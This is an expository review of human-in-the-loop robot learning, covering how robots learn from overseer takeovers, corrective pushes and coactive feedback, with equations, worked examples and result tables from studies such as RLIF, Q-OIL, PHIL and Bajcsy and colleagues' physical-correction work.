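### Valuing the overseer's action above the robot's

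When an overseer takes the controls, the robot can still calculate what it would have done. The recording then contains two actions for the same situation, one that she chose and one that she replaced. HACO (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) and PVP (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023), which researchers tested in driving simulators, teach the robot to value her action more highly. PVP does this by reducing

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_robot) + 1)²

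which pulls the value of her action towards +1 and the value of the robot's towards −1. The usual update for action values, with the reward set to zero, then spreads these values to situations in which nobody took over. HACO widens the gap between the two values without fixing what they should be, and also penalises behaviour that leads to takeovers.

Neither method needs a task reward, which is useful in driving, where good behaviour is hard to write as a formula. But the overseer's action gets the higher value whether or not it was better, and the robot has no other information that could show that a correction was a mistake.

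Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, combine this kind of ranking with a task reward. Their system first learns from successful human attempts which action people would take in each situation, and how valuable it is. This becomes the reference action. The critic incurs a penalty if it values the reference action below that estimate, but not if it values it more highly. For up to ten robot steps before each takeover, the system also reduces

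max(0, c + Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_reference))

where *c* is the cost of one step. This is zero once the robot's action is worth at least *c* less than the reference action.

Finally, the system lets the robot choose freely among actions close to those people have taken, and discourages other actions. This worked better than penalizing the robot for departing from the reference action. After about 70 minutes of training to route two cables, the robot succeeded 90% of the time without this imitation penalty and 45% with it, though each version was trained only once. On a gear-fitting task, removing the limit on the robot's choices raised success from 95% to 100%.

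On five tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, with final success rates of 91.7% to 100%. Its advantage over HIL-SERL is hard to judge because HIL-SERL's results differ greatly between studies.

| Study | Tasks | HIL-SERL's final success |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Assembly, handover, Jenga, flipping an object | 100% on each |
| Lin and colleagues | Moving a ring, insertion, wiping, folding | 75–90% |
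| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Insertion, routing a cable | 84–100% on insertion, 0% on cables |
| Luo and colleagues (ReF-HIL) | Pushing a block, unscrewing a cap, gears, plugs, cables | 0–16.7% |

Training time may explain some of this. The original experiments lasted one to six hours per task, while Iavorskaia and colleagues stopped after 20 or 45 minutes. The tasks, robots and operators also differed. In the ReF-HIL study, HG-DAgger, an imitation method, outperformed HIL-SERL on all five tasks, whereas imitation had been far behind in the original study. A result from one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that one way of using takeovers is generally better than another.

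### Improving a robot that already works

HIL-SERL learns most of a task through practice, but many newer systems begin with a policy that already works some of the time. Res-HIL keeps such a policy fixed and trains a second one to adjust its actions:

a = a_base + a_adjustment

The adjustment starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves as before. If the fixed policy moves the arm 4 millimetres to the left and the overseer moves it 1 millimetre to the right, the second policy should learn an adjustment of 5 millimetres to the right. It does so by reducing

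−Q(s, a) + 0.005 × ‖a_adjustment‖² + 0.4 × ‖a_adjustment − (a_human − a_base)‖²

with the last term applied only where there is a human action to learn from. Res-HIL also subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards of the three robot steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last. Success earns 10, so these penalties are too small to outweigh it.

Iavorskaia and colleagues started with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations. In a task that involved routing and inserting a cable, Res-HIL raised the policy's success rate from 70% to 100% with three cameras, and from 46% to 88% with two cameras that could not see the obstacle. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations reached only 92% with three cameras and 80% with two. In a simpler peg task, Res-HIL reached 100% after 8 minutes. Without the term for imitating corrections, success was only 20% after 30 minutes, and without the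 penalties before takeovers it was 92%. The robot could in principle have learned from the reward alone, but copying the overseer's corrections made learning much faster.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined corrections with the robot's own experience on a larger scale in π∗0.6 (2025), a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its training method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, and labels actions by their estimated advantage. The model learns to tell better actions from worse ones, and when it is in use, its designers set the label so that it produces the better ones. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without repeating them. Gu and colleagues note that RECAP trains in rounds, so the robot can't use what it learns from new experience until offline training is done.

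Gu and colleagues' own system, TIDE, updates a model with 3 billion parameters while the robot is working. It labels each sequence of 50 actions as human or robot, and discards sequences that contain both. The model learns to predict actions from the situation and the label:

average of ‖π(s, label) − a‖²

This is a simplified form of the actual loss, which also trains the model to predict future video. In use, the label is always "human". The model still learns from the robot's own actions what tends to happen in each situation, but it need not treat them as equal to the overseer's. When fitting the screwdriver bit, the robot completed 80% of the task's stages on average, compared with 65% without the labels and 67.5% when the model learned only from the human sequences collected during practice.

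TIDE gives the robot an updated policy after every five successful episodes. The whole process took less than an hour per task but required eight high-end processors. Updating during the session made little difference to the final result. Compared with a robot that kept its initial policy throughout practice and trained only afterwards, with the same number of updates, TIDE completed the same number of trials on one task and only one or two more out of 20 on the others. The benefit was that the overseer could work with an improved robot before the session ended. She also took over less often as the session went on, though this was not a controlled test of learning.

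### Previewing the robot's next move

An overseer who can see only what the robot is doing now may step in too late. Jiang and colleagues' system, PHIL, uses a headset to show her the planned path of the robot's hand for the next 1.5 seconds. If the path looks wrong, she takes over before the robot follows it. While she is in control, the headset keeps showing a new plan every half second, and she hands back control when she sees one she likes.

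Each rejected plan, A⁻, forms a pair with what the robot actually did over the following 1.5 seconds, A⁺. PHIL then trains the policy to reduce

−log σ(β × [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

where ℓ is the policy's imitation error for a sequence of actions, β sets how strongly the difference counts, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce the correction and less likely to produce the rejected plan. This is the same kind of comparison that Ji and Chen used for ratings.

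With five correction episodes per setting, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials on average and HG-DAgger in 44.0%. With a pretrained vision-language-action model, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. But PHIL used previews and HG-DAgger did not, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. Each figure below is the success rate over 25 trials.

| Learning method | Takeovers | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
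|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Without previews | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Imitation | With previews | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Imitation | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preference | Without previews | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Preference | With previews | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Previews did not reliably help a robot that only imitated the corrections. They helped much more when the robot also learned from the rejected plans. However, this preference method did very badly when only some corrections came from previews, while imitation did better with this mixture than with either kind alone. PHIL may therefore be hard to use in practice, where an overseer will sometimes miss a problem in the preview and have to correct it afterwards.

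### Handing takeovers to a program

Lin and colleagues reduced the overseer's work by training a separate program to decide when a robot needs help. Their system, UniIntervene++, can let the robot's policy act, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a scripted routine for the task. The program chooses the option with the highest estimated value, with a small penalty for giving help. A person can still take over for safety.

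A robot that gets a lot of help may often succeed at a task it can't do alone. UniIntervene++ makes the policy act alone at intervals and measures its progress along the demonstrated path. If the policy keeps passing these checks, the periods without help become longer. In training on a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%.

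Across five tasks, Lin and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 89.67%, and people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 83.67% and 54% for HIL-SERL. The robot still needed as much help overall, with a program or a person assisting it for 56% of the steps. Most of this help depended on knowledge that people had already built into the system. Without the scripted routine, success was 0% on both tasks they tested this on, so the method saves human effort only where someone can write a routine that already completes much of the task.

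## What does the moment of a takeover reveal by itself?

Even before the overseer steers, a takeover shows that she was no longer willing to leave the robot alone. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies her will learn to brake hard at the last moment. It would do better to learn to avoid situations where she has to step in. The paper also argues that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well.

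According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), Spencer and colleagues showed that the moment of a takeover reveals how much error a person will tolerate.

### Rewarding distance without a takeover

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used takeovers to teach a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre private road. The car chose its steering angle and speed from one camera's image and its current speed and steering, with no map or examples of good driving. When it left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over, which ended the attempt. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so an attempt earned more the further the car got before a takeover.

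Kendall and colleagues reported the best performance of each method over the same 250 metres.

| Method | Training | Metres per takeover | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7.35 | 34 |
| Driving straight at constant speed | None | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learning from raw images | 35 attempts, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 attempts, 15 minutes | No takeover | 0 |

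The compressed images came from an autoencoder, as in Deep TAMER. The results show that a car may need little instruction to learn a simple task, but the car drove at no more than 10 km/h and was tested on the same road it trained on.

A takeover is evidence about the car's driving only if that driving caused it. The safety driver sometimes had to take over because other drivers needed the road, and could delete those attempts. Kendall and colleagues saw that a car could avoid takeovers by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. They expected the signal to weaken as the car improved and takeovers became rare.

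Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, trained a wheeled robot to drive along pavements by predicting takeovers. A person followed it with a remote control and took over when it hit something, or was about to, or when it headed into the street or a driveway. A neural network learned to take the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering actions, and to predict the probability of a takeover at each step. The robot then chose the sequence with the lowest total,

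p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

carried out its first action, and planned again. If one plan has predicted probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, and another has 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12, the robot starts on the second, because 0.25 is less than 0.75. The robot chose only its heading, so it could not avoid takeovers by standing still.

Six hours of driving produced 17.4 km of data with 1,926 takeovers, about one every nine metres. On 2.3 km of pavement it had never seen, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers. A robot that imitated the recorded driving, leaving out the last two metres before each takeover, averaged 13.4 metres. After Kahn and colleagues had the robot practise on a further 1.3 km and retrained it, its average on that stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, although it had already seen the stretch by then.

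Kahn and colleagues also tested their own version of Kendall and colleagues' algorithm, with a reward of −1 for a takeover and 0 otherwise. It averaged only 2.0 metres. All three methods learned from the same recordings, so this algorithm failed to extract information that the recordings contained. Kendall and colleagues had instead trained their car as it drove, which exposed it to the consequences of its own latest mistakes. Kahn and colleagues also had no access to the original code and could not reproduce the method exactly.

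### How RLIF assigns blame

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) uses the same minimal reward, but the robot practises while an overseer watches. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0, with no separate reward for completing the task. The overseer may steer for a few steps before handing back control, and the robot learns from those steps without copying them, as in HIL-SERL.

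Reinforcement learning passes the penalty for a takeover back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later has a value of about −0.82. If another action at that point would have avoided the takeover altogether, its value is 0, and the robot learns to prefer it. The car in the braking example can therefore learn to slow down early, even if its overseer never showed it how.

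This only works if takeovers tend to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues model the overseer as having two separate abilities. As an actor, she has a policy that determines what she would do with the controls. As a judge, she has an estimate of action values, Q_judge, which may reflect a much better policy than her own. She takes over with probability

0.95 if Q_judge(s, a_overseer) > Q_judge(s, a_robot) + δ
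0.05 otherwise

where δ is how much worse than her own action the robot's action must be before she objects. The 5% allows for lapses in both directions.

This rule has a limit. Suppose δ is 1 and the overseer correctly values the delivery robot's three corridors at 2, 5 and 8, but would steer into the middle one herself.

| Robot's choice | Value | Comparison | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
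| Left | 2 | 5 is more than 2 + 1 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 is less than 5 + 1 | 0.05 |
| Right | 8 | 5 is less than 8 + 1 | 0.05 |

The robot learns to avoid the left corridor, but the signal doesn't distinguish 5 from 8. The robot may settle on either, because the overseer compares its choice only with her own.

### What the theorem guarantees

Luo and colleagues give a limit on how far a robot trained with RLIF can fall short of the best possible policy:

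V_best − V_robot ≤ min(V_best − V_judge, V_best − V_actor) + δε / (1 − γ)

V_judge is the value of the policy behind the overseer's judgement, and V_actor is the value of her own behaviour. The number ε measures how often the robot's choices differ from those of the judge's policy or the actor's, whichever is larger. For DAgger, the same analysis gives

V_best − V_robot ≤ V_best − V_actor + δε / (1 − γ)

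Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the judge's 98 and the actor's 90, with δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. The last term is 0.02/0.01, or 2. RLIF can fall short of the best policy by at most 4 points and DAgger by at most 12. These are worst cases, so RLIF's smaller maximum does not prove that it will do better on a given task.

The guarantee seems to contradict the corridor example, in which a perfect judge still let the robot settle for 5, but its proof uses a wider takeover rule. Under that rule, the overseer also steps in when the robot's action is more than δ worse than what the judge's policy would do. At the junction, she would take over from a robot in the middle corridor because she knows the right one is better, even though she would then steer it down the middle herself. This is odd at a junction but reasonable for someone who can see that a peg is tilted and cannot straighten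 it with a joystick.

The theorem also assumes that a robot acting exactly as the overseer does would give her no reason to take over. Under the wider rule, this requires each of her actions to be within δ of what her judgement favours. Over a long task, these differences can add up to at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 points in the example above. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an overseer who judges like an expert but acts like a beginner, who is the person RLIF is meant to help most. Any evidence that RLIF works with such an overseer has to come from experiments.

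### Expert judges with poor control

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated two-legged walker, a simulated one-legged hopper and a simulated robot hand that turns a pen. Programs of varying skill acted as the overseer. In the table, a score of 100 on the walker or hopper matches a reference expert, and the pen scores are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Overseer's skill as actor | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
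|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90% | 88.47 | 42.87 | 73.47 |
| Pen | about 40% | 80.87 | 34.13 | 60.00 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.04 | 28.33 | 28.53 |
| Walker | about 110% | 108.99 | 106.51 | 53.55 |
| Walker | about 70% | 99.66 | 75.62 | 44.75 |
| Walker | about 20% | 102.85 | 19.11 | 11.94 |
| Hopper | about 110% | 109.17 | 93.76 | 80.30 |
| Hopper | about 40% | 108.42 | 103.90 | 40.66 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108.01 | 75.12 | 25.20 |

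The most striking case is the walker with a 20% actor, where RLIF reached 102.85 and HG-DAgger, which copies the overseer's actions, reached 11.94. However, the overseer in the RLIF run judged the robot's actions with values learned from a 110% expert. HG-DAgger's overseer did not have these values, and stepped in whenever the robot's action differed enough from what the weak actor would have done. RLIF therefore had access to expert knowledge that HG-DAgger did not.

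When Luo and colleagues made the judge worse, the walker's score fell.

| Actor's skill | 110% judge | 60% judge | 10% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 110% | 108.99 | 85.91 | 78.90 |
| about 20% | 102.85 | 66.80 | 33.55 |

With a 10% judge, RLIF still did better than the 20% actor it learned from, but worse than imitating the recordings that every method started with, which scored 44.46. The quality of the judge mattered far more than that of the actor, since a poor actor with a good judge produced a much better walker than a good actor with a poor judge. Results for the good actor with a poor judge also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 50 points.

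Those starting recordings also complicate the results because they came from expert-level performances, 50 for the hopper and 10 for the walker. The robot stored them with a reward of 0 throughout. Takeovers at random times give no information about which actions are bad, yet the hopper still scored 103.90 with random takeovers and a 40% actor. The expert recordings probably explain much of that score. The timing of takeovers mattered more clearly on the walker with the weakest actor, where random timing gave a score of only 19.11.

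A 20% actor still helped the walker, which may also seem puzzling because the takeover rule compares the robot's actions with the actor's. It possibly helped because a single fall gives a walker a low score. An actor with a low total score may still choose well in most situations, and the comparison is useful in those.

### From a simulated overseer to a person

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm with a 3D mouse. Using camera images, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It started with five imperfect recordings and succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes including resets. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds. A robot can therefore learn a precise task from a person's takeovers. The test cannot isolate the effect of their timing,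 because the person's corrective movements also became part of the robot's training data and helped it reach the hole.

Attempts at the peg task were also short, lasting at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so a robot had little opportunity to avoid takeovers without finishing the job. *GAINS* (2026) reports that on a cabinet-opening task, RLIF with its original reward performed about as well for about 3,000 steps as a version that also received rewards for success and penalties for unsafe behaviour. Its performance then dropped rapidly, because it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers and nothing directed it towards the goal.

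A lenient overseer makes this problem worse. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a simulated overseer who knows the best action and steps in when the robot's action is worse by more than a threshold, B. At the junction, with B = 1, she objects to both the left and the middle corridor. With B = 4, she objects only to the left one, so the robot can no longer tell 5 from 8 by her silence. RIFT, a method that also uses a policy the robot already had, consistently beat RLIF in these tests, by the largest margin when the overseer was lenient and the earlier policy was good.

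### What prompts people to step in

All these simulated overseers react to the robot's latest action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked whether people do the same. Eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. They were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. The researchers had separately trained a program on each task, and used its estimates of state and action values to assess what the robot and the people did.

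If people objected to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have been unusually poor just before takeovers. They were about as good, relative to the best available action, as at other times. The difference was in the robot's recent progress, measured as

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

which is the change in the value of its situation over the last *k* steps. This was lower before takeovers than elsewhere, for every participant and every task.

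Suppose a robot makes nine consecutive moves, each 0.3 worse than the overseer's own choice would have been. If δ is 1, no move is bad enough to trigger RLIF's takeover rule, so the chance of a takeover stays at 5% per step. But a person watching the whole sequence sees the robot fall about 2.7 behind and steps in. RLIF then assigns the −1 to the ninth move, though it was no worse than the other eight. Discounting spreads the penalty back to those eight, but also to any good moves before them.

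Parents appear to judge a learner's prospects in a similar way. *When Bayesians take over* found that parents decide whether to take over from a child based partly on how likely they think the child is to succeed.

People may also take over because of what they predict will happen. In an example from *MILE* (2025), a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop, and a person takes over because she expects it to hit the jar. *MILE* models her decision using what she thinks the robot will do, how bad the result would be, and how much effort it takes to step in. The same behaviour might therefore prompt a takeover from someone holding a joystick but not from someone who has to cross the room.

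Teegavarapu and colleagues built their own model of takeovers, in which a person is more likely to step in when progress over the last *k* steps is below a threshold. They fitted it to part of the human data and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
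| Poor recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress model was the best of the three, but it was wrong about five times out of six when it predicted a takeover. Its fitted threshold was a change in value of −0.158 over nine steps, so it detects the agent getting clearly further from the goal more than it detects a lack of progress. For example, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, a fall in value from 0.80 to 0.64 means the goal has gone from about 22 steps away to about 44.

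The instructions may explain some of the finding. The researchers taught participants a takeover protocol beforehand, and they describe participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the protocol told participants to take over in those situations, they were partly following instructions.

### How good the corrections were

The same data support Luo and colleagues' premise that correcting is hard. By the reference program's estimates, an average takeover action left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from the goal overall. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

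These estimates may somewhat underrate people's actions. A task can have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often pursued a different one from the robot's final policy. A program that learned one solution may undervalue the first steps of another.

The researchers recorded takeovers throughout training but reported the quality of the takeovers by participant and task, not by stage of training. An average of 60% could hide a shift from very useful corrections early on to mostly harmful ones towards the end.

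In a separate test, four people each supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. RLIF learned neither task within its budget of 8,000 steps for one and 12,000 for the other. HIL-SERL also failed, even though it has a task reward, so the small budget was probably part of the reason. One of the tasks took about 400 steps to complete, compared with at most 50 for the peg task, so many more actions might have caused each takeover.

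The test also shows how much results can depend on the simulated overseer. The progress model put the six methods in the same order as the four people did. The model based on single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger more than people's takeovers did. RLIF's own simulated results came from an overseer that followed the rule RLIF assumes.

### A bonus for trying what the overseer did

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) gives a small bonus, *b*, to each step that the overseer controls, instead of penalising the step before the takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to explore similar actions, and the task reward then determines whether they were any good.

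Long takeovers can already make a mistake look valuable, and a bonus could make this worse. Suppose *b* is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and a robot's mistake leads to a ten-step takeover. An ordinary critic would pass the bonuses back to the mistake, adding about 0.95 to its value, almost as much as a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. The task critic ignores the bonus and learns in the same way as HIL-SERL's critic. The optimistic critic learns towards

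r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

where Q_task is the task critic's estimate and *b* is zero unless the overseer was in control. Since the value of the next situation always comes from the task critic, the bonus raises the value of the overseer's action but not of whatever came before it. The policy then maximises the optimistic critic's values, with a small additional term for imitating the overseer. As takeovers become rarer, steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the robot's experience, and the task reward dominates.

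Performance fell as the researchers increased the bonus with a single critic, but with two critics it was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. Q-OIL also did best in the test with four people. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the arm.

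Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks that need two arms. They compared Q-OIL with reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero.

| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
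| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The success rates come from 30 trials for the bottle and only 10 for the beans.

Q-OIL still depends on how well the overseer acts. In simulation, its results improved with better overseers, though its lead over the other methods was largest with the weakest ones, who completed 42% to 58% of attempts themselves. With a perfect overseer, most of the methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger's plain imitation was competitive.

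## How does an agent infer a goal from a push or a nudge?

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table, and the overseer pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from that height. If the robot only copied her correction, it would dip at that point and then climb back to its old height. She wanted the mug to stay low all the way to the table. To keep it low after the push ends, the robot has to treat the push as evidence of what she cares about.

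Robots traditionally treated pushes as disturbances. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the plan when they let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should revise its goal and complete the rest of the task differently.

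### From a push to new weights

The robot in their method describes each path by a few features, such as how high the mug is and how long the path is. Each feature has a weight, *w*, and the path's score is

w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + …

where Φ₁ is the total of the first feature along the path, Φ₂ the total of the second, and so on. The robot plans the path with the highest score. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the overseer judges paths by the same features, but with weights that the robot cannot see.

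When she pushes, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push. It keeps the two ends fixed and moves the neighbouring points along smoothly. The bent path is the robot's guess at what she would prefer. The method assumes that she is more likely to want a path if it scores well by her own weights and does not take much effort to bring about. After an approximation that makes the calculation fast enough to run during the task, the logarithm of the probability of her push is

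w · [Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)] − effort

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature and adding the results. One push should not change the weights too drastically, so the robot also subtracts a penalty for moving away from its old ones. The effort does not depend on the weights and drops out, so the best new weights maximise

w · [Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)] − ‖w − w_old‖² / (2α)

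The maximum is where the derivative is zero, which gives the update

w_new = w_old + α × [Φ(pushed) − Φ(planned)]

Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the difference in its feature between the two paths, and α sets the size of the step. Here is an example with invented numbers and α = 2:

| | Height | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pushed path | 0.40 | 0.55 |
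| Difference | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Old weight | 0 | −1 |
| New weight | −0.4 | −0.9 |

At first the robot scores paths only by length, giving the planned path −0.50 and the pushed one −0.55. With the new weights, the scores are −0.69 and −0.655, so the pushed path is better. The robot then searches for the best path under the new weights, and that path may stay low for the rest of the journey.

Learning weights can take fewer corrections than changing the path directly. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, simulated a person who wanted a robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. After four corrections, a robot that learned weights avoided the laptop by itself. A robot that only bent its path after each push needed more corrections, because each push changed only the nearby part of the path. Weights can also carry over to new objects, so a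 robot that learns to stay close to one table will stay close to a second.

### Testing the method with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update on a seven-jointed arm with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks, starting with a different fault in each: it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to correct the robot with as little pushing as possible. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control.

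People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its paths were closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated it much higher on most of the survey's seven-point scales.

| Survey scale (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
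| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". A robot that replans its whole path can change its behaviour in places the person never touched, so it may be harder to predict than a spring.

These results show that learning from a push is better than ignoring it, but the learning problem was very easy. In each task, the robot considered only two features, its speed and the one whose weight was wrong. It needed to learn only that weight, so it never had to work out which feature the push was meant to correct.

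### One push, several changes

A person who presses down on a seven-jointed arm may also tilt the cup or pull it towards herself. The update treats all these changes as deliberate. Suppose her push lowers the height feature by 0.20 and accidentally raises the tilt feature by 0.10. With α = 2, the weight on height falls by 0.4, as she intended, but the weight on tilt rises by 0.2. The robot has learned that she likes a tilted cup, and she will have to correct that too.

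In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues introduced a version that assumes each push is meant to correct a single feature, and updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed the most. In the example, that feature is height, so the tilt weight stays the same. The features must be on comparable scales, since otherwise the choice would depend on the units. The person can still correct several features during a task, with a separate push for each.

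Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who wanted a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The two versions behaved identically when the simulated person made perfect corrections.

Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told all of them how each version worked. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

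| Result | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights overall | No significant difference | Better with one at a time |
| Cup angle on the learned path | Better with one at a time | Better with one at a time |
| Cup height on the learned path | Worse with one at a time | Better with one at a time |

Updating one weight at a time also led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had to undo fewer mistakes. But they did not push for less time or with less force.

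The method was built for correcting one feature but did better when two were wrong, possibly because some downward pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. When only the height was wrong, the robot would have responded to such a push by updating only the tilt weight, and so learned nothing about height. When the angle was also wrong, that update could still be useful.

Both versions also treat successive pushes as independent. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that they are often connected. Suppose a person lifts a robot arm over a vase and then presses it back down. If the pushes change the height feature by +0.2 and −0.2, their effects on the height weight cancel out when treated separately. Taken together, the pushes show that she wants the arm high near the vase and low elsewhere.

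### Learning from slight improvements

A push rarely shows the robot the best possible path. Research on coactive learning, in which a person responds to each proposal with a slightly better one, suggests that it doesn't have to. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) presents an algorithm for this called the Preference Perceptron. In each round, the system makes a proposal, the person improves it, and the weights change by

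w_new = w_old + Φ(improved) − Φ(proposed)

This is the same update as for a push, with α = 1. The main difference is that a coactive learner uses the new weights for its next proposal, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot uses them to finish the current task.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee about regret, which here means how far a proposal falls short of the best one by the person's own standard. Suppose each improvement closes at least a fraction κ of that gap, apart from an occasional shortfall, ε. After T rounds,

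average regret ≤ (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) / (κT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (κ√T)

where *w** is the person's own set of weights and R limits the size of the features. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, no proposal can be more than 2 points worse than another. With no shortfalls, the guarantee is then:

| Share of the gap closed each time | Most average regret after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
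| 10% | 2 | 0.2 |

Small improvements are therefore enough in the long run, but they can take many rounds. After 100 rounds that each close a tenth of the gap, the limit is still 2, the worst possible result, so it guarantees nothing. The shortfalls also raise the limit, however long the person continues. If they average 0.05 and κ is 0.1, they add 0.5.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies this approach to the paths of robot arms and proves a similar limit when the person's feedback is an improvement only on average. This condition is more realistic because people sometimes make a path worse by accident. The guarantee is harder to apply to a push during a task, because the robot, rather than the person, constructs the corrected path by bending its own plan, and the person may not consider the result an improvement.

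A correction can contain even less information than a slightly better path. In corrective-advice COACH, which Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar developed for continuous actions such as speed or steering angle, the person signals only "more" or "less". The algorithm assumes that the action was wrong by a fixed amount, *e*, and uses

a_target = a + h × e

where *h* is +1 for "more" and −1 for "less". If a delivery robot enters a corner at 1 metre per second and *e* is 0.2, "less" sets a target of 0.8. The policy moves towards that target in this situation and similar ones. The algorithm also learns to predict the person's corrections. When she keeps correcting in the same direction, it takes larger steps, and when her signals alternate, it takes smaller ones.

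This is easier than demonstrating the right speed and, unlike a −1, shows the robot which way to adjust. But the robot learns what to do at the corner without learning why. If the person wanted it to slow down because the floor was wet, the robot will still slow down there when the floor is dry. Updating the robot's goal would handle this better, if the robot had a feature for wet floors.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

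Suppose the robot has a feature for height but none for tilt, and the overseer twists the cup upright, accidentally lowering the arm a little. The robot can interpret the correction only in terms of height, so it infers that she wants the cup lower. She then has to lift it again, and the arm may move up and down for the rest of the task. Updating one weight at a time does not help, because the robot always picks one of the features it has. Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not help either, because every goal it considers is wrong.

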